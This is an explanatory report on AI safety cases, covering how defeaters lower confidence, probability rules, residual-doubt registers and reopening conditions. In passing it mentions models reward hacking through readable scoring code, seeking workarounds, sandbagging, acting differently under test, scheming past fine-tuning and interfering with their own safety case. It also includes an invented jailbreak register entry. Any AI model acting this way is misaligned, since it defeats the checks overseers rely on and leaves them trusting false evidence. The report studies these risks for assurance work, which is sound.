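A report that "the model reward hacks" puts every part of the safety case in doubt because it gives no reason to think any part is unaffected. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that such reports state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the evaluators decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

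Suppose a developer finds hacks in 12 of 400 test runs, all on tasks where the model could read the scoring code. The developer hides the code, repeats the 400 runs and finds none. If the developer would have noticed any hacks, the true rate on the repaired tests is probably below 0.75 percent, and the new scores can replace the old ones. The developer also has to check that the model hasn't found another way to hack the tests. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds after the developers of the Qwen models blocked one route to the answers.

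Repairing the tests does not resolve the doubt about training. To address that doubt, the developer can search the training records for rewarded hacks and train a second copy of the model with the loopholes closed, as Jose and Stastny did for comparison. If the two copies behave alike in both chats and long tasks, the hacks probably taught the model little beyond hacking.

People can check the model's reviews by repeating a random sample of them and planting known faults in the rest to see how many the model reports. The developer can also count how often all the AI checkers on a panel miss the same planted fault, and use that rate in the safety case instead of multiplying their separate error rates. Sampling real sessions after release would show whether these results hold outside the laboratory, though the developer can't rely only on the suspect model to read them.

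## How much should a defeater lower confidence, and what does refuting it restore?

A defeater should lower confidence in a claim according to how likely the defeater is to be true and how much it would weaken the claim if true. Refuting it removes that reduction. Confidence ends up higher than it started only if the starting figure already allowed for the doubt.

The three values in Assurance 2.0 can't represent how much a defeater should lower confidence, because one open defeater makes a claim unsupported no matter how unlikely the defeater is. Some engineers therefore also give each claim a probability.

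### Confidence in the system and in the argument

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million per year. That is the system's risk if the argument is right, and a reader also needs to know how likely that is. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts have been right 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent measures the reliability of the forecasts, which corresponds to the probability that the safety argument is right.

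Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two figures in one formula:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is confidence in the argument. Say that P is 95 percent, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

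or about one in 20,000, which is fifty times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would therefore hardly help, but raising confidence in the argument to 99 percent would cut the risk to about one in 90,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby use similar reasoning in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) to explain why aircraft certification works. If assessors are 90 percent confident that a design has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no such failure will happen, however many flights there are. An AI system with a known, dangerous jailbreak can't have this guarantee. It certainly has a fault, so the chance of harm keeps growing with use.

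### The product and the sum of doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for passing confidence up an argument. Both start from the fact that a claim follows if everything beneath it is true, including the side-claims. For two supporting claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If the truth of A makes B neither more nor less likely, the last factor is just P(B), and confidence in the higher claim is the product of the confidences in its supporting claims. This product rule assumes that the supporting claims are independent.

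The other rule adds up doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The argument breaks if at least one of its parts is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

A negative result counts as zero. This rule does not assume independence, as Bloomfield and Rushby confirm in their 2025 report, though Barrett and colleagues write that it does too. Suppose A and B are each 90 percent likely. Both are true 81 percent of the time if they are independent, 90 percent if they are always false together, and 80 percent if they are never false together, which is the figure the sum of doubts gives.

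Multiplying the confidence in each claim can give too pessimistic a result when the claims share causes. A well-run team that detects attacks quickly will probably also shut the system down quickly, so the two claims tend to be true together. Backup checks are different because only one has to succeed, and a common cause can make them all fail.

Both rules also ignore the chance that the claim is true for some other reason. A developer might take two days to detect an attack instead of one, save two days on the next step, and still meet a seven-day deadline. A low product means that the argument probably has a false premise, but it doesn't mean that the claim is probably false.

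### The seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues apply both rules to their claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. They made up the inputs:

| Supporting claim | Confidence, given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
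| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component is the side-claim that there are no delays between these activities, at 0.8. The product rule gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives zero.

To reach 95 percent overall, the components have to be far more certain. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.3 percent. Summing the doubts gives about the same answer, since a total doubt of 5 percent allows about 0.7 percent per component. By the product rule, an argument with a hundred components would need about 99.95 percent for each. Barrett and colleagues think that even 99.3 percent would be extremely hard to achieve. One component is a forecast of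 whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked this example in 2025 and got 21.8 percent. Their figure is higher only because it leaves out the side-claim about delays. They argue that the product is exactly right here, even without independence, because each activity begins where the previous one ends. The estimate for revising the safety case is already conditional on someone having detected the attack, which is the "given A" in the formula, as long as the people who supplied the estimates understood the question that way.

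### Which defeater should developers investigate first?

The fragment has two defeaters. One is that past attacks of new types have gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the monitoring. The other is that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the monitoring defeater would raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.85, which would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. They suppose that refuting the shutdown defeater instead would raise the 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.20.

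Refuting both would raise it to only 0.28. The sum of doubts wouldn't show any of this progress, because the doubts would still add up to 1.15, leaving confidence at zero.

Developers with limited time have to choose where to start. Barrett and colleagues recommend beginning with defeaters that attack a step of reasoning, and then those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

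(chance that the defeater is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

All three inputs are between 0 and 1, and developers can give them different weights. With equal weights, the scores are

monitoring: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38

shutdown: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

so the developer should look into the monitoring first.

The gain in confidence hardly affects this ranking. Without it, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Because the formula adds the gain to the probability, a defeater that makes no difference to the claim can still score high if it is probably true and easy to check. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how much the ranking depends on the weights. A simpler fix would be to multiply the probability by the damage, so that a harmless defeater scores zero.

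In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities in the score with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now far out of date, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel assessed eight defeaters from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of being sustained. It gave the eighth, that a model would scheme and get around fine-tuning, a 19 percent chance.

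The answers were repeatable, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake, whatever roles they play. The panel had also avoided extreme probabilities in an earlier trial on 100 forecasting questions, although its forecasts there were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. This tendency may explain why seven quite different defeaters got almost the same figure. The panel judged a template, so its figures are weak evidence about any particular system. A developer could repeat the experiment with a current model and the evidence from its own safety case, but would still need some defeaters with known outcomes to check whether the answers were accurate.

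### Does refuting a defeater restore confidence or increase it?

Barrett and colleagues leave this question open. Diemert distinguishes three answers:

- On the eliminative reading, the work of refuting a defeater earns extra belief in the claim.
- On the deductive reading, refuting a defeater only gives back what the defeater took away.
- On the strict reading, any unresolved defeater completely defeats the claim, even if there is other support for it.

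Ordinary probability theory explains why the first two both seem right. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a defeater is true. The claim is 30 percent likely if the defeater is true and 95 percent likely if it is false. Before anyone investigates, confidence in the claim should be

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.82

If an investigation refutes the defeater, confidence rises to 0.95. If it sustains the defeater, confidence falls to 0.30.

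A developer who had the doubt in mind from the beginning would have started at 0.82, so refuting it increases their confidence to 0.95. A developer who had never thought of it might have started at 0.95 and dropped to 0.82 when a reviewer raised it, so refuting it restores their confidence to 0.95. Both developers should end up at the same figure because they now have the same evidence.

The calculation also shows that an investigation does not change confidence on average. It adds 0.13 four times out of five and takes away 0.52 one time in five. A developer who is sure that a test will go well should already be more confident before running it.

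Diemert warns that on the eliminative reading a claim could reach full belief without any positive support. Total probability avoids this because the 0.95 needs its own justification. If there is no evidence for or against a claim, its probability might be 0.5 even without the defeater, and refuting the defeater can't raise it further.

Sometimes an investigation does more than refute the defeater. Suppose the developer holds an unannounced drill to find out whether staff follow the shutdown procedure under pressure, and the staff take the system offline in two hours. The result refutes the defeater and is also new evidence that the developer can meet the one-day limit, so confidence could rise above 0.95. If an investigation is inconclusive and leaves a 5 percent chance that the defeater is true, confidence rises only to about 0.92.

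**Checking whether the estimates fit together.** The same formula can expose inconsistent inputs. Barrett and colleagues put confidence in the monitoring claim at 0.6, the chance that its defeater is sustained at 0.75, and confidence after a refutation at 0.85. For these to be consistent, the claim must still be about 52 percent likely if the defeater is sustained:

0.75 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60

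But the claim is that monitoring detects *every* novel attack within a day, and the defeater is that such attacks go unnoticed for weeks. If the defeater is true, confidence in the claim should be close to zero. The starting figure would then be about 0.21 instead of 0.6, and refuting the defeater would raise overall confidence from 0.06 to 0.25, a much larger gain than the one in the priority score. The figures were only illustrative, but a real team could easily make the same mistake if it estimated each number separately.

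### When nobody had thought of the doubt

A surprising defeater also shows that the developer's list of doubts was incomplete. The developer who started at 0.95 did so because the list seemed complete. If a reviewer finds a serious doubt missing from it and the developer refutes that doubt, the claim survives, but the developer's search for doubts has still failed at least once.

Suppose the developer now thinks there is a 15 percent chance of another problem that nobody has noticed and that would be just as damaging. Confidence after the refutation is

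0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

Confidence is now 10 percentage points lower than before the reviewer said anything, even though the reviewer's specific doubt turned out to be wrong. To restore confidence, the developer has to look for similar problems. If a thorough search finds none and cuts the 15 percent to 3 percent, confidence recovers to about 0.93.

The original 0.95 was too high because it left no room for doubts that weren't on the list. If the developer had allowed for them from the start, the reviewer's discovery would have been less surprising. How much an unexpected doubt should lower confidence depends on the kind of doubt. If it concerns an unusual feature of one test, it has little bearing on the rest of the safety case. If the doubt is that the model may have been sandbagging, and nobody had considered this for any test, the developer should probably reconsider every claim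 that depends on the model having tried.

### Networks, ranges and words

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect the things that influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each. It can represent dependence that the product rule ignores. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, engineers test software using an oracle, a program that decides whether each output is correct. (In a test of an AI model, the scoring program is the oracle.) A mistake in the specification can cause errors in both the software and the oracle, and then faulty software may pass. In the network, the oracle is the weak point. The report gives a 33 percent chance that faulty software passes, which falls to 13 percent if the specification must first pass a separate check.

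The probabilities printed in the report give about 14 and 8 percent, not the published results. Entering one row of a table incorrectly into the software would produce the published results. The difference doesn't matter here because the authors say they made up the inputs, but readers would have trouble noticing such an error in a real safety case.

Networks also need many numbers. Diemert extended a network to include defeaters and applied it to a fragment of an argument about a car's cruise control. The fragment has nine boxes and needs 17 numbers, eight of which are weights for how strongly one box affects another. The result is 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 means complete uncertainty, which Diemert interprets as moderate belief.

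Dempster-Shafer theory lets people leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between "true" and "false". Suppose a developer assigns 0.8 to the claim that a model is incapable of a task, 0.05 to the opposite claim, and leaves 0.15 uncommitted. Evidence of sandbagging, an undercutting defeater, might make most of the belief uncommitted, changing the figures to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. A demonstration that the model can do the task, a rebutting defeater, might shift most of the belief to the opposite claim, changing them to 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. A single probability that the model is incapable would fall in both cases and wouldn't show this difference.

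Dempster-Shafer theory has difficulty combining sources that disagree. Suppose one expert is 99 percent sure that the filter caused a failure, another is 99 percent sure that the network did, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to the model. Dempster's original rule discards the conflicting beliefs and keeps what the experts agree on, so it assigns 100 percent to the model. Researchers have proposed many other rules but haven't settled on one. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the theory because Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to resolve conflicts before they calculate anything.

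Diemert's method, Certus, expresses confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" and has rules for combining them. Words suit the vague judgements that experts make, but people understand them differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

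Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid degrees of confidence altogether. They call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which means that the evidence is plentiful and consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its method is recognised. Developers may also treat a claim as an assumption if they can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Every other claim is uncertain, and the uncertainty spreads to the claims that depend on it. In their example, a program seems to find cracks in photographs as well as experts do, but the top-level claim is still uncertain because experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure.

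Hafver and colleagues object to probabilities because 0.7 looks the same whether it comes from ten years of data or from a guess. This is a good reason to record where each number came from, but not necessarily to do without numbers. Like the three values in Assurance 2.0, their verdicts don't distinguish one small uncertainty from many large ones. They accept this because they think developers should keep working on any argument with uncertainties left. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

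### The case against numbers

Under the product rule and the sum of doubts, a more thorough safety case usually gets a lower score. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident that a test was sound. A reviewer asks for the assumptions behind this, and the developer lists five and gives each 98 percent. Their product is about 90 percent, so confidence has dropped although only the level of detail has changed. Either the 95 percent was too high or the 98 percents are too low, and the rule gives no way to decide which. A developer who wanted a better score could leave assumptions out. Baconian counts have the opposite flaw, since a longer list can raise the score.

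The problem is extreme in large arguments. In an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument four levels deep, in which each claim rests on three others and a side-claim. If each of the 256 components at the bottom level is 99 percent certain, the product rule gives about 8 percent for the top-level claim. Yet aircraft with large safety arguments are very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that the rules don't account for how such systems are built. An aircraft's control system repeats its calculations many times a second and has backups, so it corrects many small errors before they matter. An engineer can adjust the result by hand to allow for this, but the final figure then depends on the adjustment.

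The inputs are subjective too, and different assessors may give very different figures for the same evidence. Barrett and colleagues count 13 of the 19 practitioners Diemert interviewed as having a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one as having a positive one. Practitioners complained that the methods need too many inputs, lose information and produce results that are hard to explain.

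In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They choose a formula according to how the supporting claims work together. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the choice makes a large difference:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
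| All are necessary and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each covers the whole risk by an independent method | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

These formulas allow extra evidence to raise confidence, which the old rules did not. But the new method can also give strange results. In one of the report's examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. The assessors are only 90 percent sure that they are independent, so the method multiplies by 0.9 and gets 89.5 percent. Adding the analysis has therefore made the assessors *less* confident than testing alone did. This can't be right, because the tests are worth just as much if the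 analysis turns out to add nothing. Even in that case confidence would be 95 percent, so the combined figure should be at least

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

Bloomfield and Rushby defend numerical confidence mainly by requiring an argument to pass a logical check first. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier methods of calculating confidence and found implausible results in all of them. An average, for example, can hide a fatal weakness, since nineteen claims at 99 percent and one at 5 percent average 94 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no reviewer would accept the 5 percent claim as true, so the argument would fail the logical check before anyone calculated an average.

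This reply deals with obviously weak claims, but not with many small doubts. Suppose an argument needs twenty independent premises, each 95 percent likely. A reviewer could reasonably accept each one and pass the argument as sound, but the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36 percent. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who believes every sentence in a book and still expects the book to contain a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby want a later calculation to draw attention to premises that are weaker than the rest. Here no premise stands out, so the reviewer also has to look at the product of the probabilities.

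Because Assurance 2.0 puts soundness first, it also provides no numbers while defeaters are open, which is when developers most need help deciding what to investigate. Barrett and colleagues' priority score departs from the method by providing numbers at this stage. A rough estimate may be good enough for deciding what to investigate, because the developer only has to know which doubt matters more. If the ranking stays the same when the estimates vary within a reasonable range, the developer can act on it without believing that confidence is really 0.17.

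## How are unresolved defeaters recorded, accepted and reopened?

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a system while some defeaters are still open. An open defeater becomes a residual doubt only when someone has assessed its risk, written down why that risk is acceptable, and accepted it under their own name. Until then, under Assurance 2.0, the claim it targets stays unsupported.

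In their 2022 report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it looks odd for assessors to become confident that a system has no dangerous faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They argue that this is justified because each ignored doubt carries very little risk.

### Which doubts can remain?

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by asking how a claim could be false despite the argument for it. The argument may have a gap, so that its premises don't guarantee the conclusion. Even without a gap, some evidence may be misleading or a reasoning step may be wrong. They split the probability of error along these lines and assume the worst wherever they have no figure, which gives an upper limit:

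chance that the claim is false ≤ deductiveness doubts + evidential doubts + interior doubts

Each term is the combined probability of the doubts in one category. If the terms are 1, 2 and 1 percent, the claim has at most a 4 percent chance of being false. This limit holds only if the developers have found all the doubts.

In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest adding contextual doubts, which concern outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control.

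| Category | What may be wrong | Example for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The argument leaves out a possibility | The list of attack scenarios is incomplete |
| Evidential | Many pieces of evidence share a small weakness | An automatic grader sometimes mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal |
| Interior | The reason given for a step is weak | The developer explains poorly why a test score corresponds to real danger |
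| Contextual | The world outside the system changes | Attackers get better tools after release |

Developers may accept an interior doubt if assessors agree that the step is correct and only find its explanation weak. If assessors suspect that the step itself is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to investigate and eliminate the doubt, because correcting one step may force changes to the steps around it.

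Contextual doubts probably overlap with deductiveness doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a deductiveness doubt is that a system designed to survive two faults might encounter three, which is a doubt about the environment. Attackers with better tools are also a possibility that the argument left out, so adding a fourth term to the formula would count some doubts twice. Barrett and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. The "contextual" label is still useful in a register of doubts, because work on the system before release can't settle a contextual doubt, and someone has to keep watching for changes outside the system.

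### How small must the risk be?

Bloomfield and Rushby grade each doubt by its risk, which is its likelihood multiplied by the severity of the failure it could lead to. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. Negligible doubts stay below it even in large numbers. A group of minor doubts is manageable if the developer keeps their total risk below the threshold. At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable minor ones may remain.

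In their example of an unmanageable group, software checks programs automatically and passes the cases it can't decide to human reviewers. Each mistaken review might leave in a bug that users would rarely encounter, but enough of these bugs could make the program fail unacceptably often. Narrow jailbreaks can add up in the same way. Suppose a developer knows of 50 that would each let through 0.05 percent of attempts to get dangerous help. None seems worth delaying a release for, but together they could let through 2.5 percent.

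The estimates only need to be precise enough to show which side of the threshold a doubt is on. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on expert judgement, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no method for making the assessment.

The software for Assurance 2.0 stores each grade as a number: 4 for significant, 3 for minor, 2 for negligible and 1 for doubts that nobody has graded yet. Sorting the list from highest to lowest puts the ungraded doubts at the bottom, although any of them could turn out to be the most serious. It would be safer to put them at the top.

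Thresholds also differ between organisations. OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one where a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In Barrett and colleagues' 2026 paper on understanding, an imaginary robotics company sets its limit for unacceptable harm at $10 million over the lifetime of its products. A fault that could cause $100 million of damage and no deaths would be below OpenAI's threshold but far above the robotics company's. A company that builds a model into its own product therefore can't simply copy the developer's list of accepted doubts.

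### Attacks that nobody has imagined

Some doubts are very hard to assess. In the cyber example, the developer relies on monitoring to catch new types of attack. Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to accept a doubt about whether the monitoring is fast enough. Experts would have to estimate how likely a new type of attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day, and how much harm it would do in that time. They can't do this convincingly for attacks that nobody has thought of, which are the ones monitoring was supposed to deal with.

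Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that the system and its surroundings could withstand a surprise. This seems right, because the likelihood of a surprise is often too high to be the reason for accepting the doubt. Suppose three unforeseen types of attack appeared in the past year. If they keep arriving at random at the same average rate, the chance of at least one in the next three months is

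1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.53

The true chance of a surprise attack may be higher if attackers' tools are improving. With a 50% chance of a surprise attack each quarter, the developer can accept the doubt only by showing that any such attack would do limited damage.

In one such entry in the 2026 paper, a team member playing the decision-maker recorded only a partial understanding of how an AI coding agent might misbehave, because nobody could list all the ways. The decision depended on this, so the entry relies on an argument that limits how severe the harm could be without identifying its cause. Such a limit is plausible for a robot whose speed and force are physically restricted, but less so for a model that can reveal dangerous knowledge, because nobody can take back an answer once an attacker has read it.

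### Who accepts the doubt?

Feakins and colleagues want each remaining risk to have a named owner. Bloomfield and Rushby ask the evaluators of a safety case to finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they judge the system safe or unsafe, or say that the case is insufficient to decide. The evaluators also explain why their judgement deserves trust, stating among other things that they understand the system and have actively looked for doubts, and identifying evidence that could prove them wrong. Identifying that evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away if it appears.

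The person who accepts a doubt rarely understands every part of a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues (2026) therefore allow "warranted deference", in which a decision-maker relies on an expert's understanding of part of the case. The decision-maker must know what that part contributes and give reasons for trusting the expert. One of their test questions asks what the decision-maker would do on learning that the experts had not adequately understood an accepted risk either. This question is useful because a risk could otherwise be signed off in a register without anyone having understood it.

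Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This separation is sensible because the people who assess a risk don't also have to weigh it against a launch date. But "leadership" is too vague an owner for an individual doubt, because each member can assume that another has read the entry.

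Accepting defeaters is also an easy way to make a weak safety case look finished. Barrett and colleagues list warning signs that a case is coherent only because its writers left out inconvenient facts. One sign is that the writers acknowledge a doubt in one place but ignore it in the overall conclusion. A reviewer can check for this by tracing each accepted doubt up to the top-level claim and seeing whether it affected the stated confidence.

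They also warn that an AI agent working inside a company could interfere with its own safety case, for instance by making the case too complicated to follow or creating pressure to accept it. If a model helps maintain the register, it shouldn't be able to change a defeater's status or severity without a person's approval.

### Two kinds of register

For the robotics company's safety case, Barrett and colleagues recorded 18 defeaters in a table with columns for the category, target, doubt, status and severity. These six entries are shortened:

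| Target | Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees | AI differs from people in speed and volume of output | Superseded | Low |
| Claim about "basic situational awareness" | The term has no precise definition | Open | Moderate; the authors think the gap can be closed |
| Claims that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness | Both rest on the same method of testing | Open, acknowledged | High |
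| The same two claims and their evidence | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument; irrelevant to the arguments about controls |
| Top-level claim, with a target of 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the target or assessed confidence in the claim | Open | Moderate |
| Side-claim that the company has identified all residual risks | Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High; more evidence would not settle it |

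The severity column is the most useful part of the table because many of its entries include what could be done about the doubt or which argument it affects. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the company can't accept the doubt in the last entry because its risk is above the threshold. More evidence won't help, so the company would have to reduce the possible harm or change the claim.

The status column is less clear, with seven different wordings for 18 defeaters. One is "addressed, unresolved", although in Assurance 2.0 a defeater marked "addressed" no longer counts against the case. There are also no columns for an owner, a date or a reason for acceptance. This is understandable in a research exercise, and Barrett and colleagues say the case is too immature for an assessment of residual doubts. None of the 17 unresolved defeaters is a residual doubt yet, because nobody has accepted any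 of them.

In the second register, the decision-maker records how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it.

| Item | Understanding | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No | No action |
| Whether recalling faulty code from products already sold would work | Partial | Not yet, but it will at deployment | No action for now |
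| How well the oversight controls perform | Their role only | Yes | Learn more, defer to an expert with good reason, or don't decide |
| Where the target of 1 in 10,000 comes from | None | Yes | The same three options |

Barrett and colleagues call a gap in understanding "felicitous ignorance" if the decision doesn't depend on it. For example, a driver doesn't have to understand the chemistry of brake fluid. A gap that the decision does depend on is a defeater against the decision-maker's claim to understand enough to decide.

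The two registers differ on the target of 1 in 10,000. The first lists its missing derivation as a moderate problem. In the second, the decision-maker doesn't understand the derivation at all and shouldn't decide without learning more or finding a good reason to defer to someone. An executive who read only the first register could easily approve the project without asking where the number came from. The second register therefore adds a useful warning, but the evidence for using this register is thin because members of the research team played the decision-makers and nobody took the tests the team had designed to check understanding.

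The entry about products already sold also shows that a doubt is accepted only for a particular decision. The company was deciding only whether to keep investing in the project, so the doubt about recalls could wait. Someone will have to reopen it before deployment, even if the doubt itself has not changed.

### An entry for a known jailbreak

A register for an AI system would need a few more fields. The invented entry below continues the earlier repair-time example, in which 1 percent of attempts get past the safeguards and the expected number of serious harms is 0.01 per year, against a limit of 0.02.

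| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target claim | The safeguards let through no more than 2 percent of attempts to get dangerous help |
| Defeater | A known jailbreak gets past the current safeguards; if it spread, about 20 percent of attempts would succeed |
| Kind | Rebutting: the claim would be false while the jailbreak was circulating |
| Evidence | A specialist found it in 25 hours and a second tester reproduced it; it works on 34 of 40 dangerous test requests; searches of logs and public forums found no other users |
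| Status | Sustained, and accepted as a minor residual doubt on 1 December 2026 |
| Risk | 0.0005 expected serious harms; the limit for a single doubt is 0.001 |
| Effect on confidence | Falls from 95 to about 86 percent until the repair |
| Reason for acceptance | A full repair takes 60 days; an emergency patch takes 10 days but would block many harmless requests |
| Owner | The head of deployment, by name, who can suspend the service |
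| Expiry date | 30 January 2027 |
| Reopening conditions | The jailbreak or a close variant appears outside the company; the model, filter or available tools change; any emergency patch takes more than 10 days; a tester without specialist skills finds the jailbreak |

The risk figure assumes a 10 percent chance that the jailbreak spreads before the full repair. If it does, the developer issues the emergency patch, and for 10 days harms accumulate at a rate of 0.2 per year instead of 0.01:

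0.10 × (0.20 − 0.01) × 10/365 ≈ 0.0005

If the emergency patch took 30 days instead of 10, the result would be about 0.0016. The doubt would then be significant, and the head of deployment couldn't accept it. A slow patch for some other jailbreak would show that the 10-day assumption was wrong, so it is one of the reopening conditions.

Confidence falls to about 0.86 (0.90 × 0.95) because the claim is false in the one case in ten where the jailbreak spreads. Under Assurance 2.0, accepting the doubt makes the claim count as true again, but the lower figure should stay in the register until someone repairs the safeguards. Accepted doubts also reduce the margin between the estimated harm and the limit. If the developer has set aside 0.005 expected harms per year for residual doubts, ten entries like this one would slightly exceed that amount.

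The 10 percent chance that the jailbreak spreads is the least certain number. The owner should know who supplied it and what would change it, especially since the developer benefits from a low figure. The evidence field records the result, effort and scope of the attack without describing how it works, so that the register doesn't help spread the jailbreak.

### The dispute over DeepMind's defeaters

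The reviewers also wrote that nobody can accept residual risks while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this is too strict. Bloomfield and Rushby define residual doubts as potential defeaters that developers have been unable to eliminate or mitigate, and Bloomfield was one of the reviewers. If no unmitigated defeater could remain, there would be no residual doubts to accept. The reviewers more reasonably recommend that any remaining defeater have a risk assessment that someone has made, communicated and accepted.

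DeepMind could have started with a sentence for each defeater about its likelihood and worst consequences. Precise figures might have been guesses, but the method doesn't require them. The larger obstacle was the lack of a threshold, because DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, the company wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers. They are right, because without a threshold nobody can tell a minor doubt from a significant one.

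They also suggest that reviewers estimate the residual risk before reading the developer's estimate, so that it doesn't influence them. For a register, reviewers would get the list of defeaters first and the severity ratings later.

### How developers record doubts in 2026

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR has reviewed at least two of them, the summer 2025 pilot report in October 2025 and the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. The reviewers of DeepMind's case call this the closest work to their own, though they themselves had little contact with the developer. Contact matters when deciding whether to accept a doubt, because a reviewer can ask the developer to explain decisions that the published report may not.

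Some evidence, including the details of working attacks, has to stay confidential. The reviewers want developers to state that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. A public register could similarly list every defeater with its target, status and severity but withhold the attack itself. Outsiders could then at least see how many serious doubts a developer had accepted and for how long.

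In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards). Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

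In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that includes safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews are natural points for the acceptance of a doubt to expire. For example, a doubt about whether a model would misuse internet access may be minor while the model runs in a sealed environment. It becomes much more serious when thousands of employees connect the model to their own files and accounts, so accepting the doubt for research shouldn't count as accepting it for staff use.

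### What should reopen an accepted doubt?

People update a dynamic safety case while the system is in use, and new evidence can change the status of its claims. An ordinary safety case can be accurate at release but wrong a month later. In the robotics example, the top-level claim covers three months and a stated configuration (the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions). If any of these changes, the company has to repeat its evaluation before the agent can add code to the product again. Barrett and colleagues note that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, impose the same kind of obligation.

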